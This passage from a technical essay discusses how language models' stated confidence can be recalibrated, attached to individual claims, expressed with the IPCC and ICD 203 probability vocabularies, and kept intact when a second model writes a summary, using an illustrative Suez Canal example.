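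Weighting can still help when all the votes come from one model, as it did for GPT-4.1 nano in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. For that improvement, the model had to score right answers higher than wrong ones at least some of the time. If it had given every reply the same score, weighting would have produced the same result as an ordinary vote.

### Models that receive each other's confidence

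Agents can also share their confidence levels before they settle on an answer. Xia and colleagues describe debate systems in which each agent attaches a confidence level to its contribution, so that the others can decide how much to rely on it. In other systems, agents also list their assumptions and unresolved questions.

The LProp experiments test something similar under controlled conditions. One agent sees private evidence and passes its view to another, which must combine it with new public evidence. With Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues compared three handoffs: probabilities for the candidate answers alone, a 128-token text summary, and LProp's full record. The full record led to the most right answers on all four question sets and corrected more of the initial errors than either alternative. This is better evidence that probabilities alone are sometimes not enough than the earlier Qwen-1.5B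 experiment, because it measures whether the final answers are right.

Confidence in text form gave very different results for the two models. AUQ, the method that keeps confidences and explanations in a text memory, had these AUROCs:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: AUQ | Qwen3-8B: LProp | Mistral-7B: AUQ | Mistral-7B: LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
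| Yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics (MMLU) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Several sources (HotpotQA) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

On three of the four sets, Mistral-7B's AUQ confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones more often than not. Another agent that gave more weight to Mistral's confident answers on those three sets would have done better to ignore the confidence.

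## Ways to keep confidence attached to answers in a summary

A summary can keep the confidence that a model stated in each answer if a program stores the two together and prints the confidence itself, so that the summarising model writes only the prose. Suppose a model gives these answers about the Suez Canal (the confidences are invented):

| | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The canal opened in 1869. | 0.95 |
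| C2 | Building it took ten years. | 0.90 |
| C3 | It was 164 kilometres long when it opened. | 0.70 |
| C4 | It cost about 430 million francs. | 0.40 |

A second model then produces this summary: "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work. It was 164 kilometres long and cost about 430 million francs." The summary includes all four answers, but the cost now sounds as certain as the opening date, so a reader with time to check only one fact has no reason to choose the cost.

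The following procedure aims to prevent this:

1. Store each answer as a claim record, so that its confidence can't end up with another claim.
2. Recalibrate each confidence before display, so that the summary doesn't spread an inflated number.
3. Have the summary cite record identifiers and let a program insert the confidences, so that the model can't drop or rephrase them.
4. Work out a new confidence when claims merge, so that a number for one claim doesn't seem to cover several.
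5. Use a fixed vocabulary, so that "likely" always stands for the same range.
6. Compare each sentence with its record and reject sentences that shift, so that stronger wording doesn't contradict the number beside it.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Experiments support both recalibration and printing numbers beside a fixed vocabulary. Tools for comparing sentences exist, but researchers developed them for source texts written by people. The other steps are only proposals.

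### One record for each claim

A simple record needs only two fields, one for the answer and one for the confidence. To elicit numerical confidence, Tao and colleagues asked for a reply with both fields labelled and the confidence given as a score from 0 to 100. A program can read such a reply without interpreting any prose.

Two fields don't show what the number covers or where it came from. Xia and colleagues list what gives an uncertainty signal its meaning: what it is about, how someone will use it, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. They offer the list as a way to describe systems and haven't tested whether storing these details reduces errors. A record based partly on their list might look like this:

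| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C3 |
| Claim | The Suez Canal was 164 kilometres long when it opened. |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.59, from 200 marked history answers |
| What the confidence covers | The length at opening, not the length today |
| Whose confidence | The answering model's, before recalibration |
| Evidence | The model's memory; no document checked |
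| Reason for doubt | Later work lengthened the canal |

Recording what the confidence refers to matters most when the claim itself contains a probability. If a model is 80% sure that a drug helps 30% of patients, a careless summarizer could report that the drug has an 80% chance of helping a patient. The record also needs both confidence figures, because the model stated 0.70, while 0.59 is an estimate from its past results.

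The last two fields address a complaint by Shi and colleagues that people can't learn how to resolve a doubt from a single number. From the reason for doubt in this record, a reader can see that they should look for the length in 1869. Climate scientists have a similar practice. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees.

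The system should create the records when the model answers. If the model gives one confidence for a paragraph with five claims, no later program can work out the confidence for each.

### Recalibration and false precision

Suppose the developers have graded 200 of the model's earlier answers to history questions and fitted a Platt function to them, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$. The four confidences in the example become 0.89, 0.81, 0.59 and 0.35. Recalibration is the best-tested step, although its tests used sets of questions and not summaries.

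Miscalibration is a good reason not to print a model's raw confidence in a summary, and some people would rather leave the numbers out because of it. If a model's answers at 0.90 are right only 60% of the time, printing "90%" repeats the error and makes it look like a measurement. But omitting any indication of confidence is harder to justify, because the claim then appears as a plain statement, which readers may well take as even more certain.

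Recalibrated numbers are imprecise too. If 40 of the 200 marked answers had a confidence near 0.90, and 80% of those were right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.06$$

The true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower, so the summary should print "about 80%" instead of 81%. A Platt function may do somewhat better because it uses all 200 answers. If there are no marked answers for this kind of question, it is safer only to rank the answers by confidence, for example by noting that the cost is the least certain of the four. The ranking may still be useful when the confidence levels are wrong, provided the model's confidence on such questions is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

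### Letting a program insert the confidence

The summarising model receives the records without their confidences and writes, for instance, "The canal opened in 1869 (C1)." A program then looks up the confidence for C1 and replaces the identifier with "(about 90%)". Because the model never receives the number, it can't round it, turn it into "probably" or move it to another sentence.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways to add hedges to answers. In one, the hedge goes after the finished answer, so the answer's content can't change. In the other, a language model works the hedge into the sentence, which may change the content if the model does it badly. This comparison is based on how the two methods work, not on measured failure rates.

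The model can still leave out an identifier, cite the wrong record or add its own hedge, as in "It probably opened in 1869 (about 90%)". A program can easily detect a missing identifier or one that matches no record. To find added hedges, it could give a model Liu and Cohan's prompt for listing the hedges in a sentence. That prompt deliberately skips phrases that mention historical records or other sources, so it would miss a hedge such as "according to some records". An identifier for the wrong record is harder to detect, because the program has to compare the meaning of the sentence with the claim.

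### Claims that share a sentence

If the model writes "The canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work (C1, C2)", the program can detect from the two identifiers that the sentence makes two claims. The simplest solution is to put each identifier directly after its claim, which requires no new number.

If the sentence needs a single number, the program can calculate the lowest and highest possible probability that all its claims are true. For these two claims, with recalibrated confidences of 0.89 and 0.81, the range is 0.70 to 0.81. For all four claims, it is 0 to 0.35, which is too wide to be useful except as a warning.

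The program could also prompt the answering model for its confidence in the joined claim and store the result as a new record. The model's reply may account for how the claims depend on each other, for example if it calculated the ten years from the opening date. But the new number would need its own recalibration on joined claims, and there is no evidence yet that models answer this kind of question well.

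When one finding in an IPCC report depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell the report's writers to evaluate and report the certainty of each separately. A summary can do the same by giving each claim its own sentence.

### Two official vocabularies

A fixed vocabulary gives each phrase a range of probabilities, and the program picks the phrase whose range contains the number. The IPCC has used such a scale for its reports, and American intelligence analysts have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015).

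| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

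The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". ICD 203 suits a program better because its ranges share only their endpoints. The program still needs a rule for those endpoints, such as 80%, and for values below 1% or above 99%. ICD 203 also lists a second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely", and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

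In both standards, "confidence" means something different from a model's stated confidence. The IPCC's five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", summarise the evidence and agreement behind a finding, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. A model's stated confidence is a probability, so it belongs on the likelihood scale. Summarising 0.89 as "high confidence" would wrongly suggest that someone had reviewed the evidence.

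The US intelligence directive ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse the two. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive left confidence levels undefined and agencies used them inconsistently. A shared set of confidence terms therefore does little to standardise meaning unless the terms are defined.

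Official scales also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). "Likely" starts at 55% in ICD 203, 60% for NATO, and 66% for EFSA and the IPCC. The answer for the canal's length, with a confidence of 0.59, is therefore "likely" only under ICD 203.

### How readers interpret the terms

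A published scale for probability phrases has little effect on readers who don't see it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each one, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw the ICD 203 range in brackets after the phrase, another could open a table of the ranges, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and the fourth had no ranges.

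Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range, from $L_1$ to $U_1$, matched the official one, from $L_2$ to $U_2$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

When official ranges were given in brackets, they overlapped with readers' own interpretations of phrases such as "very unlikely" by 66% on average, compared with 32% when no ranges were given. Putting the ranges in a table or in hover text helped only slightly. Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by the full span they cover together. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, an overlap of 53%.

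Readers could have scored 100% by copying the range in brackets, so the increase to 66% partly measures copying. It also means that many people read the official range and still gave a different one. But the comparison with the table is clear evidence about layout. In an earlier experiment with IPCC statements, which Wintle and colleagues describe, readers opened a linked table only about one time in eight. Consistency with the IPCC's scale was 40% with ranges in brackets and 27% with the link. (The two experiments measured consistency differently, so 40% and 66% aren't comparable.)

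Other evidence favours printing numbers in the text. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports consistent criticism, in the research it reviewed, of probability words used without numbers. Readers tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. According to Fordham University, an international study found that adding numbers helped readers in every country studied and doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

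Words like "likely" are ambiguous even to experts. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described an avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to someone who has to warn skiers.

Numerical ranges may be enough without probability words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's probability scale. Readers did significantly better with numerical ranges, with or without words beside them, than with words alone. These experiments all concern statements by human experts, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a language model's recalibrated confidences.

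### A best guess that is "unlikely"

A fixed vocabulary can make a low-confidence answer sound wrong even when it is the best one available. The answer that the canal cost 430 million francs has a recalibrated confidence of 0.35, which is "unlikely" in ICD 203. "It is unlikely that the canal cost 430 million francs" sounds like a reason to reject the figure, but it may still be more probable than any other, because the remaining 65% covers many alternatives.

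Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied this effect of wording in eight experiments with 4,150 participants (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). In one of them, 481 people in the UK read a forecast that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both phrases suggested a probability of around 20%. When asked to complete the forecast with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". People were also more likely to think that a scientist who used "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists (48% against 22%).

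In a later experiment, a range of 10–33% drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did. These were climate forecasts, not answers to factual questions, but they suggest that when a best guess in a summary has a confidence below about one half, the program should print the number and leave out "unlikely". The sentence can then read "The best guess at its cost is 430 million francs (about 35%)."

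### The finished summary and the problem of clutter

With ICD 203 terms and rounded numbers, the summary in the example becomes:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1869 (very likely, about 90%). Building it took ten years (very likely, about 80%). It was 164 kilometres long when it opened (likely, about 60%). The best guess at its cost is 430 million francs (about 35%).

A reader can now see that the cost needs checking first and the length second. But the text is tiresome to read, and a summary of forty answers in this style would be much worse. People ask for summaries to save time, so it is reasonable to object to the clutter.

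The IPCC's guidance suggests a partial solution. It allows authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. A summary could similarly print numbers only below a chosen level and explain the rule in the text:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work. It was then 164 kilometres long (about 60%), and the best guess at its cost is 430 million francs (about 35%). Each claim without a percentage is at least 80% likely to be right.

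This version has half as many confidences in brackets and keeps those most likely to change what a reader checks. The word "each" matters because the chance that both unmarked claims are right could be as low as 70%. A higher cut-off would be wise if mistakes would have serious consequences, especially as 0.81 is close to the current one and the recalibration isn't exact.

The program has to select which numbers to leave out. If the model does this, a missing number could mean either that the claim is strong or that the model omitted its confidence by mistake. Readers may also overlook the closing rule, as they overlooked the linked tables, so the shorter version needs testing against the longer one.

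In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment that added percentages to two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA. The percentages showed the probability that a judgement was valid, which is close to the meaning of stated confidence. For judgements that don't justify an exact figure, a contribution to an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication proposed letting authors narrow a term's usual probability range when the data allow it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

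### Comparing each sentence with its record

A summary's wording can overstate confidence even when the right number follows in brackets. In "The canal was undoubtedly 164 kilometres long (about 60%)", the word "undoubtedly" contradicts the 60%. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, about 40% of rewrites changed the certainty even when the model was instructed to preserve it, so each sentence needs a check after the model has written it.

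Their pairwise judge could do this. The program would give it the claim from the record and the summary sentence without the inserted confidence, in both orders. If the judge rated either text as more certain, the program would request a new sentence. Belem and colleagues suggest rejecting rewrites this way but haven't tested it.

In the researchers' early trial, the judge missed 9% of strengthened sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of unchanged ones. As a rough estimate, if 20% of a model's draft sentences were too strong and the rest were unchanged, the judge would accept $0.20 \times 0.09 = 0.018$ of all draft sentences by mistake and $0.80 \times 0.87 = 0.696$ correctly, so about 2.5% of the accepted sentences would be too strong. The share would probably be higher in real summaries, because the researchers strengthened the test sentences deliberately and natural changes can be subtler.

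If each unchanged sentence has a 13% chance of raising a false alarm, a summary of ten such sentences has a $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%, chance of raising at least one. The program should therefore rewrite only the rejected sentence, not the whole summary. After a few failed rewrites, it could print the claim exactly as it appears in the record.

Another limit is that Belem and colleagues validated the judge only for pairs of texts that make the same underlying claim. They say other uses need separate validation. If a sentence cites C3 but describes the canal's cost, the judge could rate the sentence and the record as equally certain and accept the sentence. The program therefore needs a separate check that the two make the same claim. Belem and colleagues' version for longer documents, which is less tested, tries to match claims before comparing them.

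### A checklist of certainty questions

Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, check a whole summary with 30 questions, which a language model wrote from a description of the task. Six of the questions form a group on certainty. They ask whether the summary:

- presents an uncertain or conditional claim as definite;
- adds confidence or precision, with words such as "proves" or "exactly";
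- reflects probabilities and frequencies accurately;
- omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests";
- keeps claims attributed to the same people, studies or evidence;
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact.

Questions in other groups cover errors that comparing certainty can miss, such as exaggerating a claim's scope or leaving out a condition that changes its meaning.

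A judging model scores each question from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores within each of the five groups, and a small neural network uses the five averages to predict whether the summary is faithful to its source. The network learns only from English examples, but Sheth and colleagues also apply it to other languages.

They tested the tool on news summaries in eight languages other than English. With the largest Qwen3 model as the judge, its balanced accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.0% for the best earlier checklist method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%. A tool that misjudges about one summary in four can help find summaries worth checking, but it can't guarantee that a summary is faithful.

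Sheth and colleagues report no separate result for the certainty questions, and the sources were news articles, not records of a model's answers. A literal "yes" indicates a fault on the question about omitted hedges but a strength on the one about accurate probabilities. If the judging model scored the questions literally, their average would mix good and bad signs. Anyone using the six questions alone would first need to adjust the scores so that a higher score always means a better summary.

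Four of the six questions check only for exaggerated certainty, so a summary that weakened every firm claim could still score well on them. The pairwise judge is therefore better for detecting changes in both directions. The checklist is more useful for finding missing conditions. On the news summaries, scoring the questions one group at a time was about one percentage point more accurate than scoring them all at once, but it takes more calls to the judging model.

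### Three measures of retention

To find out whether any of this works, researchers need to measure how much confidence survives. There seems to be no published set of measures for a model's own stated confidence, so the following three are a new proposal. Let $n$ be the number of recorded claims that appear in the summary:

$$\text{presence} = \frac{\text{claims shown with any confidence}}{n}$$

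$$\text{attachment} = \frac{\text{claims shown with the confidence from their own record}}{n}$$

$$\text{mean shift} = \text{average of (confidence shown} - \text{confidence in the record)}$$

The last formula averages only over claims shown with a confidence. A claim without a number counts as shown with a confidence if a printed rule gives its confidence, as in the shorter canal summary. The marker should compare the confidence shown with the recalibrated figure in the record, allowing for rounding.

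Suppose a model copies the confidences itself and writes: "The canal opened in 1869 (89%) after ten years of work. It was 164 kilometres long (81%) and cost about 430 million francs." Two of the four claims have a confidence, so presence is 50%. Only the opening date has the correct confidence, so attachment is 25%. The confidence for the length has risen by 22 points and the one for the opening date is unchanged, so the mean shift is +11 points.

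The mean shift can hide serious errors. If a summary swapped the confidences for the opening date and the cost, one would fall by 54 points and the other would rise by 54, so the mean shift would be zero, but attachment would reveal the swap. The most similar published measure to the mean shift is Belem and colleagues' signed difference in certainty between a source and its rewrite, but their judge reports it on an ordered five-point scale from −2 to 2, not in probabilities.

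A summary could also score perfectly on all three measures by including only C1 and C2. Researchers should therefore report how many records the summary left out and the average confidence of those records. A useful first experiment would compare three summaries of the same answers: one with no special instructions, one from a model told to keep every confidence, and one where a program inserts the confidences.
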